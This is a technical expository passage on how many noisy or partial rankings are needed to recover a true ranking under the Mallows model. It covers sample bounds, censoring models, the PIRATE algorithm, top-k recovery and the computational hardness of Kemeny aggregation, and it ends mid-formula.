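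The 1/β comes from treating every sample as the strongest possible evidence for the wrong ranking, but most of the evidence cancels out. When σ* is compared with a ranking that swaps two of its neighbours, a sample with that pair in the right order multiplies the odds for σ* by 1/φ, and a sample with it in the wrong order multiplies them by φ. Near φ = 1 the two kinds of sample are almost equally common. On average a sample adds βδ to the logarithm of the odds for σ*, rather than β, and βδ is about β²/2 when β is small.

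We can get a bound that includes m by using pairs of neighbours in the true ranking, with no alternative in more than one pair, as Fotakis and colleagues do in their lower-bound proof. Ten alternatives contain five such pairs: first and second, third and fourth, and so on. Swapping or not swapping each pair gives 2⁵ = 32 rankings. Suppose the true ranking is one of these 32 and the rule knows this.

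Swapping two true neighbours in a sample changes its distance from the truth by exactly 1 and leaves the other four pairs alone. The sample therefore orders the five pairs independently, each correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ), and the rest of the sample contains no information about which of the 32 rankings is true. No rule can do better than taking the majority in each pair. If w is the chance that a majority of n votes on one neighbouring pair is wrong, with a coin toss for ties, then no rule can succeed with probability above (1 − w)⁵ in every one of the 32 cases.

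At φ = 1/2, this bound on accuracy stays below 95% until n reaches 47, so every rule needs at least 47 samples, not just 8, for ten alternatives. Every PM-c rule reaches 95% accuracy with 55. The positional estimator and Copeland's method need at most 55, while the Kemeny rule, which is much harder to compute, needs at least 47. The misprinted exponent would have implied that 35 samples are enough for 95% accuracy, but no rule can be right more than about 90% of the time with that many.

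For general m, let h be m/2 rounded down, which is the number of separate pairs. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a standard limit on how well any test can tell two distributions apart, implies that w is at least e^(−nβδ)/4, where δ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). For ε up to 1/2, it follows that every rule needs

n ≥ ln(h/(5.6ε)) / (βδ).

Since βδ is close to β²/2 for small β, the lower bound now grows as ln(m/ε)/β², the same order as the upper bound. The table gives all of these numbers for ten alternatives and ε = 0.05:

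| φ | Chance that a sample has two neighbours in the right order | Every rule needs at least (rankings one swap away) | Every rule needs at least (separate pairs) | Enough for every PM-c rule (exact pair errors) | Enough for every PM-c rule (e^(−nδ²/2)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 8 | 47 | 55 | 123 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 24 | about 430 | about 520 | 1,102 |
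| 0.9 | 0.53 | 49 | about 1,940 | about 2,330 | 4,912 |

From φ = 0.8 to φ = 0.9, the bound from rankings one swap away doubles, while the other three more than quadruple. For large n, w is close to (√φ/(1 − φ)) · √(2/(πn)) · (2√φ/(1 + φ))^n, so Chernoff's bound has the right exponential rate and omits only the factors in front. *Mallows Ranking Models* (Tang, 2018) proves a lower bound on the chance that the Kemeny ranking is wrong when n is large, and that bound also contains the factor √(2/(πn))/(1 − φ).

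A PM-c rule does not require φ, but deciding how many rankings to collect requires an estimate of it. Tang shows that the maximum likelihood estimate of β is too high on average at every sample size, so fitted models tend to understate the noise in the votes. Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that when the true ranking is known, a single sampled ranking is enough to estimate φ with an error of order 1/√m, because one ranking of many alternatives contains many separate mistakes to count.

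### Why a fixed φ makes large elections easy

The logarithm in m assumes that φ stays the same as alternatives are added. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, warn that fixing φ changes the character of the data as m grows. The expected distance between a sample and the true ranking grows at most in proportion to m, while the number of pairs grows as m², so the share of pairs a sample gets wrong shrinks. At φ = 1/2, that share averages about 16% with 10 alternatives, 2% with 100 and 0.2% with 1,000.

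This is because the sampling procedure inserts alternatives from best to worst. Each insertion leaves the relative order of the earlier ones unchanged, so no existing pair becomes harder to order.

Boehmer and colleagues recommend the normalised Mallows model, a rescaled version that sets φ separately for each m so that the expected distance stays a fixed share of its value for completely random rankings. Adding an alternative is then like inserting one of random quality, so the alternatives move closer together and every pair becomes easier to confuse. Boehmer and colleagues prove that (1 − φ) · m approaches a constant L as m grows, and that L depends only on the chosen share.

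For large m, 1 − φ is then about L/m, and the gap between neighbours is δ ≈ L/(2m). Putting this into the upper bound gives

n ≈ (8m²/L²) · ln(m²/(2ε)),

and the lower bound from separate pairs becomes roughly (2m²/L²) · ln(m/(11ε)). Both are of order m² ln m for fixed ε. The logarithm is still there, but a factor of m² now stands in front of it, and no rule can avoid this factor.

The next table starts from φ = 1/2 and ten alternatives and compares the two ways of growing, with ε = 0.05. Its sample counts come from the bound with e^(−nδ²/2).

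| m | Samples enough with φ fixed at 0.5 | Rescaled φ | Samples enough with rescaled φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 123 | 0.5 | 123 |
| 100 | 208 | 0.906 | about 9,400 |
| 1,000 | 291 | 0.990 | about 1.2 million |

With 100 alternatives and the rescaled φ, the argument from separate pairs shows that every rule needs at least about 3,900 samples, so the earlier counts are not just the result of a loose bound.

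Boehmer and colleagues compared the two versions with real data, using three collections of rankings in which the number of alternatives varies widely: media rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify charts, and the stage results of the Tour de France. To avoid computing Kemeny rankings, they used a measure of disagreement that is easier to compute and behaves similarly. In all three collections, this measure stayed roughly constant as the number of alternatives grew, as the rescaled model predicts. Under a fixed φ, it would have fallen towards 0.

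In the Spotify charts, the fitted φ is about 0.6 for profiles with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for profiles with 160 songs. For ε = 0.05, the bound is about 320 rankings at 50 songs and φ = 0.6, and about 2,000 at 160 songs and φ = 0.8. Using the φ fitted on the short charts for the long ones would lower the second figure to about 400. Each profile has at most 31 rankings, one per day for a month, which is far too few to recover the exact order in either case.

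Three collections is a small sample, and a stable level of disagreement doesn't show that the errors follow the Mallows formula. Boehmer and colleagues also expect the classic model to fit some data better. Their example is published lists of the best smartphones, where a longer list probably adds phones that are worse than those already on it. A fixed φ and the logarithmic estimate are both reasonable there. If the new alternatives are as good as the old ones, the m² ln m estimate is safer.

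## What if each sample ranks only some of the alternatives?

A streaming customer can rank the films they have seen, but not the whole catalogue. Pairwise majorities can still recover the true ranking from partial samples if every pair of alternatives appears together often enough. The reason alternatives are missing also matters, because some patterns of missing data cause methods that otherwise work well to produce wrong rankings.

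### The selective Mallows model

Fotakis and colleagues describe partial samples with the selective Mallows model. Each sample ranks only the alternatives in a set S, which is chosen before any ranking takes place. The probability of a ranking of S is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs within S that are in the wrong order. The normalising constant is the same as for complete rankings, with the size of S in place of m.

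The pair frequency f is the share of samples that include the least frequently sampled pair of alternatives. If each sample ranks s of the m alternatives and the samples cover all pairs equally, f = s(s − 1)/(m(m − 1)). When every sample ranks all the alternatives, f = 1 and the model is the ordinary Mallows model. When each sample ranks half of them, f is just under 1/4. When each ranks only two, f = 2/(m(m − 1)), or about 2/m², and each sample is a single noisy comparison.

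This differs from hiding part of a complete Mallows ranking. With ten alternatives and φ = 1/2, a complete sample puts the last alternative above the first only about 0.8% of the time. A sample that ranks just those two reverses them one time in three, the same rate as for two neighbours. Two alternatives can't form a cycle, so the judge who compares every pair and starts again after a cycle never restarts, and no mistakes are filtered out. The chance that a sample reverses two alternatives therefore depends on how many of the alternatives between them it also ranks.

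### Why average positions fail and majorities still work

With complete rankings, sorting by average position is a reasonable way to estimate the truth. With partial rankings it can fail even without noise. Suppose the true ranking is a b c d, and the samples, all correct, are one complete ranking, three rankings of a and b alone, and three of c and d alone. The average position of b is 2, because it always comes second. The average position of c is 1.5, because it comes third once and first three times. Sorting by average position gives a c b d, and dividing each position by the length of its sample gives the same order.

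The pairwise majorities are all correct here, and this is true more generally. A sample of S is an ordinary Mallows sample whose true ranking is σ* with the other alternatives deleted, so the swapping argument for complete rankings applies inside every set. A sample that includes a given pair therefore puts it in the right order with probability at least 1/(1 + φ), whichever other alternatives it includes.

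### How many samples are enough

The proof of the upper bound needs one change from the case of complete rankings. If W samples rank both a and b, W takes the place of n, and their majority is wrong or tied with probability at most e^(−Wδ²/2), where δ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). The samples may have different chances of ordering the pair correctly, but Hoeffding's inequality requires only that they are independent and that each has an expected lead of at least δ. Since W is at least fn, adding up the errors over all pairs shows that the positional estimator succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε when

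n ≥ (2/f) · ((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))² · ln(m(m − 1)/(2ε)).

This is the bound for complete rankings divided by f, and it is of order ln(m/ε)/(f(1 − e^(−β))²), as Fotakis and colleagues state. Their proof has the same misprinted exponent as the proof for complete rankings, which affects only the constant.

They also expect similar results if each set is drawn at random and includes any given pair with probability at least f. Some pairs may then never appear, but averaging the error bound over the number of appearances gives e^(−fn(1 − e^(−δ²/2))) for each pair, which raises the required n by only about 3% at φ = 1/2.

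### A lower bound from disjoint pairs

Fotakis and colleagues also prove that for some collections of sets with pair frequency f, every rule needs on the order of ln(m/ε)/(βf) samples. In their construction, a share f of the samples rank all m alternatives, and the rest rank at most m√(f/(1 − f)) each. With these sizes, the samples contain at most fm²n pairs in total, counting a pair once for each sample it appears in.

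If m is even, we can split the alternatives into m/2 disjoint pairs, as in one round of a tournament. We can choose m/2 such rounds that share no pairs. In the round whose pairs appear least often, the pairs appear at most 2fmn times in total, or at most 4fn times each on average. So at least half of its pairs, m/4 of them, appear at most 8fn times each.

Suppose that the members of each of these rarely seen pairs are neighbours in the true ranking. Only samples that rank both members of a pair help to tell the truth from the ranking with that pair reversed. The earlier argument about rankings one swap away therefore applies with 8fn in place of n and m/4 in place of m − 1, which gives

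n ≥ ln(m(1 − ε)/(4ε)) / (8fβ).

The proof uses only the total number of times each pair appears, so it covers any design in which all pairs appear equally often. For these designs, the argument from separate pairs also carries over from complete rankings, with fn in place of n, because a sample that ranks only one member of a neighbouring pair contains no information about the pair's order. The resulting lower bound grows as ln(m/ε)/(fβ²) when β is small, which matches the upper bound.

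The table shows both bounds for ten alternatives, φ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05, when all pairs appear equally often.

| Alternatives per sample | Pair frequency f | Every rule needs at least | Enough for the positional estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/45 | 2,115 samples | about 5,510 |
| 3 | 1/15 | 705 | about 1,840 |
| 5 | 2/9 | 212 | about 550 |
| 10 | 1 | 47 | 123 |

Every row uses the same bounds on how many samples must include each pair: 47 are necessary and 123 are sufficient. Longer rankings reduce the number of samples needed because each contains more comparisons. Distant pairs are also easier to order in a long ranking, so the number of comparisons needed per pair falls, but only by a small constant factor. Exact binomial calculations give 79 appearances per pair as enough when each sample is a single comparison, and 55 when each sample is a complete ranking.

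### Sorting from single comparisons

Computer scientists study the case of two alternatives per sample as noisy sorting. In *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017) analyse a version where the better alternative wins each comparison with probability at least 1/2 + λ. For single Mallows comparisons, λ is δ/2. The algorithm passively receives N comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. The smallest expected Kendall tau distance from the true ranking that any method can guarantee is of order m³/(Nλ²), up to a ceiling of order m².

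This rate describes approximate recovery. With about one comparison per pair, N is of order m² and the remaining error is of order m/λ², so a typical alternative is a bounded number of places from its correct position. Order m² ln m comparisons are enough to recover the ranking exactly, in line with the bound for f ≈ 2/m². Setting the formula below 1 would give m³ instead, but the lower bound holds only while N is at most of order m². Beyond that, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially.

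The estimator that attains the rate is too slow to compute in general. Mao and colleagues also give a fast method. It sorts the alternatives by number of wins, treats pairs with very different win counts as settled, and recounts the wins using the estimated λ in place of the settled pairs' noisy results. If λ is not too small, the method's error is within a factor of order (log m)(log log m) of the best possible.

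An algorithm that chooses which pairs to compare needs far fewer comparisons. An ordinary sorting algorithm uses about m log m comparisons, and repeating each one log m times to suppress the noise gives m log² m. According to *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal removed the extra logarithm in 1994, and Wang, Ghaddar and Wang later bounded the constant. If p is the chance that a comparison is wrong, about

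2m ln m / ln(1/(1/2 + √(p(1 − p))))

comparisons are enough for large m. With 1,000 alternatives and φ = 1/2, p is 1/3 and the formula gives about 480,000. The majority bound for passive data calls for 291 comparisons of each of 499,500 pairs, or about 145 million.

The passive method needs so many because the hard pairs are neighbours in the true ranking, and nobody knows in advance which pairs those are. Every pair must therefore appear often enough to determine the order of two neighbours. An algorithm that chooses its comparisons can find out roughly where each alternative belongs, then concentrate on comparing it with nearby ones. But it must be able to repeat a comparison and get an independent answer, which a fixed archive of rankings doesn't allow.

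### When the hidden ranking decides what is missing

In the selective Mallows model, which alternatives a sample ranks doesn't depend on the noise. In a survey that asks for a top three, it does, because an alternative appears only if the respondent ranked it highly. In *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017) model such data as rank-dependent coarsening, in which a person ranks everything and then reports only the alternatives at certain positions. The choice of positions may be random but can't depend on which alternatives occupy them.

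Their main example uses the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each alternative a positive weight and fills the places from the top, choosing each time from the alternatives left with probability proportional to weight. Suppose a, b and c have weights 14, 5 and 1, and each sample shows only the first two places.

| Pair | Right order in the complete ranking | Right order when both are visible | Share of samples that show both |
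|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 74% | 71% | 82% |
| a, c | 93% | 76% | 15% |
| b, c | 83% | 56% | 3% |

The percentages are biased, but each stays above one half, so the pairwise majorities are still correct. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that these majorities are always correct for single comparisons from a Plackett–Luce model with distinct weights. Copeland's method and the Kemeny rule therefore become accurate as the number of samples grows.

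It doesn't hold for every distribution. Suppose 80% of people rank a b c, 10% b c a and 10% c b a, and each reports only their bottom two. Then a appears only when it comes last, so it loses every comparison in the data even though 80% of people rank it first.

Complete consensus, a condition that Critchlow, Fligner and Verducci described in 1991, rules this out. Suppose a is above b in the true ranking. Under complete consensus, swapping a and b in any ranking that has a above b never produces a more probable ranking, and under the strict version it always produces a less probable one. The Mallows model meets the strict version whenever φ < 1, by the swapping argument. The 80% example fails complete consensus, since c b a has probability 10% and c a b has probability 0.

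With a complete consensus, the majorities stay correct because the reporting rule depends only on positions. Suppose the consensus ranks a above b and the rule shows places 2 and 5. Each ranking with a in place 2 and b in place 5 has a counterpart with a and b swapped, and the rule shows the same two places in both. The first is more probable, so a beats b in the visible data more often than b beats a. Summing over all pairs of places gives the correct majority.

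The argument fails if the reporting depends on the alternatives. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give the example of a process that removes one alternative unless it is ranked last, which makes that alternative look bad however good it is. The selective Mallows model lets the choice of alternatives depend on their identity but not on the noise, and rank-dependent coarsening does the reverse. Viewers who rate only films they expected to enjoy may not fit either model.

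### Positional censoring

Migali, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings*, generalise this to positional censoring. Each sample has a list of pairs of positions, drawn independently of the ranking, and shows only how the alternatives in each pair compare. If a respondent names only a winner, the list pairs the first position with every other. If they rank their top three, it also pairs the second and third positions with every position below them.

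The number of comparisons in a partial ranking depends on how we treat the unnamed alternatives. A ranked top three out of ten contains 24 pairwise comparisons if we assume the three named alternatives beat the other seven, but only 3 if we treat the other seven as unknown.

Migali and colleagues assume a strict complete consensus and that every ranking has some chance of occurring. They show that dropping either assumption can make the problem unsolvable. For example, if rankings contain no noise and people name only a winner, the same alternative wins every time and the data give no information about how to order the others.

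Some noise can therefore help. Consider three alternatives a b c from a Mallows model, where each sample shows only the first place beating the second. With almost no noise, the samples nearly always show a beating b, and c rarely appears. With too much noise, the comparisons are close to coin tosses. The number of samples needed for the full ranking is proportional, apart from a logarithm, to

(1 + φ)²(1 + φ + φ²) / (φ²(1 − φ)²),

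which is smallest at φ ≈ 0.35. At φ = 0.01 it is about 200 times as large.

### The PIRATE algorithm

Migali and colleagues propose an algorithm called PIRATE, short for "Patching Incomplete Rankings through Transitive Edges". It finds the top k alternatives in order, and k = m gives the whole ranking. After n samples it proceeds as follows:

1. For each pair, count the N samples that compare them and work out the share that each alternative won.
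2. Compute a margin √(ln(3nm/ε)/N) for the pair, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate.
3. Draw an arrow from i to j if i's share minus the margin exceeds j's share plus the margin.
4. Add an arrow from i to j wherever a path of arrows leads from i to j. This is the transitive closure.
5. Stop if k alternatives have arrows to m − 1, m − 2, …, m − k others, and return them in that order. Otherwise, ask for another sample.

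The margins make it unlikely that any arrow in step 3 is wrong, so the combined conclusions in step 4 are also reliable. Step 4 helps if some pairs never appear together. Suppose the only comparisons in the data are a with b, b with c, and c with d, always with the right winner. PIRATE connects the arrows and finds the ranking a b c d. The positional estimator treats a missing comparison as a tie, so it gives a, b and c a counter of 2 each and orders them at random.

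The number of samples depends on an identification rate for each pair, which is the share of samples that compare the two alternatives multiplied by the square of the right order's lead in those samples. For the whole ranking, the smallest rate among neighbouring pairs, c*, decides the cost. PIRATE stops after an expected number of samples of at most

(128/c*) · ln(96m/(c*ε)).

In the example with weights 14, 5 and 1, the rate for b and c is about 360 times smaller than the rate for a and b, because b and c rarely appear together and the lead between them is small when they do. In the selective Mallows model, the rate for neighbours that appear in a share f of the samples is fδ², the same quantity that controls the positional estimator.

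Migali and colleagues also prove that, when c* is at most 1/(6m³), any algorithm that is correct with probability above 1 − ε on every problem needs at least ln(1/(4ε))/(16c*) samples on some problem with that c*. The upper and lower bounds both scale as 1/c*, apart from logarithmic factors, but their constants differ greatly. For ten alternatives, complete rankings, φ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05, the upper bound is about 13,900 samples, although 55 are enough for any PM-c rule. Much of this gap exists because the upper bound is loose. If the observed leads equalled their expected values, PIRATE would stop after about 450 samples. It would still need more than 55 partly because it must decide when to stop without knowing φ.

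For Plackett–Luce models with m alternatives whose weights differ by at most a factor of two, asking only for winners takes about m times as many samples as asking for complete rankings, and asking for the top h takes about m/h times as many. The proof for the top h assumes that h is at most m/20, so it covers a top three only when there are at least 60 alternatives. Under the Mallows model, winners are a much poorer way to learn the bottom of the ranking. The i-th best alternative comes first with probability proportional to φ^(i−1), so the worst two almost never win. At φ = 1/2, the identification rate of the last two alternatives is about 340 times smaller with winners only than with complete rankings when m = 10, and about 350,000 times smaller when m = 20.

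### Methods that fail under positional censoring

Migali and colleagues construct cases where established methods give the wrong order however much data they have. One is pivoting, which compares every alternative with a chosen one and sorts by the results. Suppose the true order is a, b, c, and a judge compares a with b correctly with probability 0.7, b with c with probability 0.7, and a with c with probability 0.6, starting again after any cycle. If the data include only the comparison between the top two alternatives in each ranking, b beats a in 30% of their comparisons and c beats a in 40% of theirs. Pivoting on a therefore puts c above b, even though b beats c in 70% of their direct comparisons.

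Borda's count, in the version they study, scores an alternative by the fraction of its comparisons that it wins. Suppose the first two of four alternatives are almost equally good and both far better than the third, which is far better than the fourth. If each sample compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the first wins about half the time and the third wins nearly always, so Borda's count ranks the third above the first. The noise-free example with average positions fails for the same reason: an alternative's score depends on which others it is compared with.

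Their case against Rank Centrality is weaker. In this method, a walker moves from each alternative to those that often beat it, and alternatives are ranked by how much time the walker spends at each. Migali and colleagues argue that if a is dominant, the time spent at b and c is determined by how often they beat a, which puts c above b as in pivoting. They leave out the walker's moves between b and c, which are not negligible. With the probabilities from the pivoting example, the walker spends about 48% of the time at a, 30% at b and 22% at c, which is the right order.

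The simulations are better evidence. Migali and colleagues compared PIRATE with Rank Centrality, Borda's count and a Plackett–Luce model fitted to pairwise comparisons. With 10 alternatives and randomly chosen pairs, all four methods performed similarly. With 15 alternatives and samples that showed only the order within the top three and within the bottom three, only PIRATE recovered the true ranking in runs of up to ten million samples. PIRATE did about as well as the others on film ratings and slightly better on a survey of sushi preferences. Neither real dataset has a known true ranking, so they judged the methods against average ratings for the films and a Borda count for the sushi, both computed from a separate part of the data.

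For these experiments, they removed the margins and the stopping rule, so PIRATE drew an arrow for any majority, however small. If every pair has a majority and there are no cycles, this version returns the majority ranking, so it is a PM-c rule. They did not compare it with Copeland's method, so the results don't show how much the transitive closure adds to plain majority counts. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues tested Copeland's method on simulated data with three to seven alternatives and one visible comparison per ranking. A fitted model of pairwise comparisons did slightly better than the other methods on Plackett–Luce data, but Copeland's method did much better than all the others on Mallows data.

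## What can be recovered from too few samples, and at what computing cost?

Exact recovery needs on the order of ln(m/ε)/(f(1 − e^(−β))²) samples. With fewer, the positional estimator usually gets some neighbours in the wrong order, but it still puts every alternative close to its true position. The Kemeny ranking is the best possible summary of the samples, but it can be very hard to compute.

### How far an alternative can be from its true place

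Fotakis and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the positional estimator puts every alternative within

O((β² + 1) · ln(m/ε) / (β³f²n))

places of its true position. Behind this formula are three ranges of sample size, each with its own bound on the largest displacement.

| Number of samples n | Largest displacement |
|---|---|
| up to order ln(m/ε)/f | order ln(m/ε)/(βf²n) |
| above that order | order 1/(βf) |
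| above order ln(m/ε)/(β²f) | 0 |

The single formula covers all three rows because (β² + 1)/β³ equals 1/β + 1/β³. The 1/β term gives the top row. In the middle row, n is at most of order ln(m/ε)/(β²f), so the 1/β³ term is at least of order 1/(βf). The threshold in the last row assumes that β is not large. In general, (1 − e^(−β))² should replace β², as in the condition for exact recovery.

For complete rankings, exact pair probabilities give a more detailed picture. Take 100 alternatives, φ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, and apply Chernoff's bound to every pair:

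| Complete rankings | Majorities order all pairs correctly that are at least this far apart | Largest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29 places | 56 |
| 100 | 14 places | 26 |
| 1,000 | 4 places | 6 |
| about 8,300 | 1 place | 0 |

An alternative can be displaced by up to twice the distance at which pairs can still be misordered, because its own counter may be too high while its rivals' counters are too low. With 100 alternatives, the guarantee for 25 samples is nearly useless, but 1,000 samples, an eighth of the number for exact recovery, fix every position to within six places. In this range, the distance at which pairs can still be misordered falls roughly as 1/√n, because the lead of the right order grows in proportion to the distance between two alternatives until they are about 1/β places apart. Four times as many samples therefore settle pairs half as far apart.

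### Why few pairs can go wrong

A short sample can easily reverse two alternatives that are far apart in the true ranking. Fotakis and colleagues therefore measure how close two alternatives are within each sample, using the true ranking of only the alternatives in that sample.

For a fixed alternative i and distance L, an alternative j is a neighbour of i if the two are at most L places apart in this sense in at least fn/4 samples. Each sample has at most 2L places within distance L of i, so the n samples together have at most 2Ln. Each neighbour takes up at least fn/4 of these places, so i has at most 8L/f neighbours.

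Now suppose that j is not a neighbour. The two alternatives appear together in W ≥ fn samples, and they are close in fewer than a quarter of those. Their majority is wrong or tied only if at least W/2 of these samples reverse them. Even if every sample where they are close does so, at least a third of the others must too. But the chance that a Mallows sample moves an alternative by t places shrinks like φ^t. To reverse two alternatives more than L places apart, a sample must move one of them at least L/2 places, which has probability of order e^(−βL/2).

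Choosing L of order 1/β + ln(m/ε)/(βfn) is enough. The first term makes a reversal unlikely in any one sample, and the second makes the probability of a reversal in a third of the samples less than ε/m². Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, the majority misorders i only relative to some of its 8L/f neighbours, which bounds the error in i's counter and so in its position. The published proof doesn't count reversals in samples where i and j are close, but counting them, as here, changes only the constants.

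One factor of 1/f comes from L and the other from the number of neighbours, and together they make the theorem weak for short samples. A displacement of order 1/(βf) is less than m only if f exceeds about 1/(βm). If each sample ranks s alternatives, f is about s²/m², so s must exceed about √(m/β). With 10,000 films and φ = 1/2, each viewer would have to rank at least 120 films, before counting the constants.

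The theorem therefore does not cover single comparisons. Braverman and Mossel (2009) prove in *Sorting from Noisy Information* that even with one noisy comparison for each pair, the maximum likelihood ranking puts every alternative within order ln m places of its true position. The positional estimator does worse because it sorts by number of losses and so weights every loss equally, whereas maximum likelihood can discount a loss that the rest of the data contradicts. With φ = 1/2, the random error in the number of losses has a standard deviation of about 0.47√m, while neighbours differ by only 1/3 of a loss on average. The positional estimator's typical displacement is thus about 1.4√m places, or 140 places when m = 10,000.

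### Finding the top k

Many applications need only the best few alternatives in order. Fotakis and colleagues show that the positional estimator returns the correct top k, in the correct order, with probability at least 1 − ε from

O( ln(k/ε)/(f(1 − e^(−β))²) + ln(m/ε)/(f²βk) )

samples, provided that k is well above 1/(fβ).

The term with ln(m/ε) is the number of samples needed to find the top group. Once n reaches that order, each alternative's majorities are correct against all but its O(k) neighbours, which leaves O(k²) doubtful pairs that involve a top-k alternative. The term with ln(k/ε) is the number of samples needed to get those pairs right. It contains k instead of m because the union bound covers only O(k²) pairs instead of all m(m − 1)/2. When both conditions hold, the i-th best alternative loses to exactly i − 1 others for i ≤ k, and every alternative outside the top k loses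 to at least k, so cycles lower down the ranking don't affect the top k.

Every rule needs at least on the order of ln(k/ε)/(βf) samples. For fixed β, this lower bound matches the upper bound once k is at least of order ln(m/ε)/f, because ordering the group then takes more samples than finding it.

In the paper's example, f = 1/ln ln m and k is of order ln(m/ε). Recovering the top k then takes about ln ln m · ln((ln m)/ε) samples, while recovering the whole ranking takes at least order ln(m/ε). The saving is nearly exponential, but it grows slowly with m. For a million alternatives and ε = 0.05, ln(m/ε) is 16.8 and ln(k/ε) is 5.8 when k = 17, so the saving from the logarithms alone is about threefold.

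With complete rankings, small values of k also work. At φ = 1/2, by exact binomial calculation, 39 samples are enough for the positional estimator to find the top three in order with probability 95%, however many alternatives there are. Almost all the risk of error comes from the pairs ranked first and second, second and third, and third and fourth. To recover the whole ranking of 1,000 alternatives, 129 samples are enough, and every rule needs at least 117.

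### Why the Kemeny ranking is hard to compute

When samples are scarce, majority cycles are common, and the PM-c condition no longer determines the ranking. The natural target is then the Kemeny ranking, which is the maximum likelihood estimate under the Mallows model. The only obvious way to find it is to compare all m! rankings by the total margin of the pairwise majorities they reverse. With 20 alternatives, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings to compare.

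Computer scientists call this task the feedback arc set problem. The goal is to remove every cycle from a graph with weighted arrows by reversing a set of arrows with the smallest total weight. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for every instance would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why the difficulty carries over to rankings. A profile exists for any choice of margins that are all even or all odd, so a Kemeny algorithm could solve any feedback arc set problem by running on a suitable profile.

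That argument may need many voters. In 2001 Dwork and colleagues proved hardness for every even number of voters from four upwards, and asked whether it also holds for three. Odd numbers are harder to handle because no pair of alternatives can tie, so the graph must have an arrow between every two. Later work proved hardness for every odd number from seven upwards, but the cases of three and five stayed open until July 2026.

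Peters's proof that finding a Kemeny ranking is hard for three voters starts from the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each node becomes a cluster of alternatives with exactly two optimal internal orders, one for each group. Each link becomes two further alternatives, which add less disagreement with the voters if the link's ends are in different groups. A Kemeny ranking therefore gives a best division of the network. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction after about four hours' work, and Peters simplified it with the help of AI models. A version in the proof checker Lean confirms that it is correct. The problem is easy for two voters, since either voter's ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Adding two voters with opposite rankings leaves every margin unchanged, so hardness for three voters implies hardness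 for every larger odd number.

Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the three-voter result, even for profiles in which every pair splits two to one. Madarasi also places the boundary between easy and hard cases at two-thirds agreement. If more than two-thirds of the voters agree on every pair, the majority ranking exists and is the Kemeny ranking. It exists because the majorities cannot form a cycle. In a cycle of three alternatives, each voter can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the three shares of support add up to at most 2 and cannot all exceed 2/3. Without ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. If support of two-thirds or less is allowed, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of voters, from three up.

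All these results concern the worst profiles that anyone can construct. Samples from a Mallows model are usually much easier.

### Exact and approximate methods

*Consensus ranking under the exponential model* (Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues, 2012) gives an early exact method that builds the ranking from the top, always extending the most promising partial ranking. In the worst case it examines all m! rankings. If the samples agree closely, it finds the answer after creating as few as m(m + 1)/2 − 1 partial rankings. Close to φ = 1, the search cannot distinguish good partial rankings from bad ones and becomes intractable.

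Newer methods first fix the order of as many pairs as they can. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, look for pairs x, y where every Kemeny ranking must put x above y. Suppose a Kemeny ranking put y above x, with a group Z between them. Moving y to just below x would gain x's margin over y and lose y's total margin over Z. Moving x to just above y would gain the same margin and lose Z's total margin over x. If x's margin over y is so large that a weighted average of the two net gains is positive for every possible Z, at least one of the moves improves the ranking, so no Kemeny ranking can put y above x.

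Each settled pair reduces the set of alternatives that can stand between other pairs, so the test becomes easier to pass when it runs again. The settled pairs often divide the alternatives into consecutive blocks, and an integer programming solver can then order each block separately. Phung and Hamel tested this on Mallows profiles with 500 alternatives and ten samples, using 100 profiles for each value of φ:

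| φ | Pairs settled | Average largest block, using majorities alone | Average largest block, using settled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 27 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 58 | 17 |
| 0.85 | 99.6% | 206 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 98.9% | 484 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 95.0% | 500 | 496 |

At φ = 0.95 the method still settles 95% of pairs, but the unsettled pairs link nearly all the alternatives into one block. With 100 alternatives and φ between 0.85 and 0.9, the fullest method made the solver 200 to 1,000 times faster on average than a commercial solver that used only the majority blocks. The solver finished all but four profiles of that size within five minutes, and those four all had five samples and φ = 0.98. On the complete rankings in PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, the method exceeded the time limit on four profiles. Most of the large PrefLib profiles have a fitted φ between 0.8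 and 0.95, so real data often fall in the range where these methods help most.

When an exact answer takes too long to compute, Copeland's method is a faster substitute. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, list it as taking order m² steps and producing at most four times as many pairwise disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. The positional estimator has the same guarantee on complete rankings. This guarantee is weak for noisy data. Every pairwise judgement disagrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, but not both, so one of the two disagrees with at most half of the judgements. A factor of four improves on that only if the Kemeny ranking disagrees with fewer than one judgement in eight.

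### Searching near a good starting order

Braverman and Mossel use the Mallows model itself to avoid the worst case. If some Kemeny ranking puts every alternative within R places of its position in a known starting order, their dynamic programme finds a Kemeny ranking in

O(m · R² · 2^(6R))

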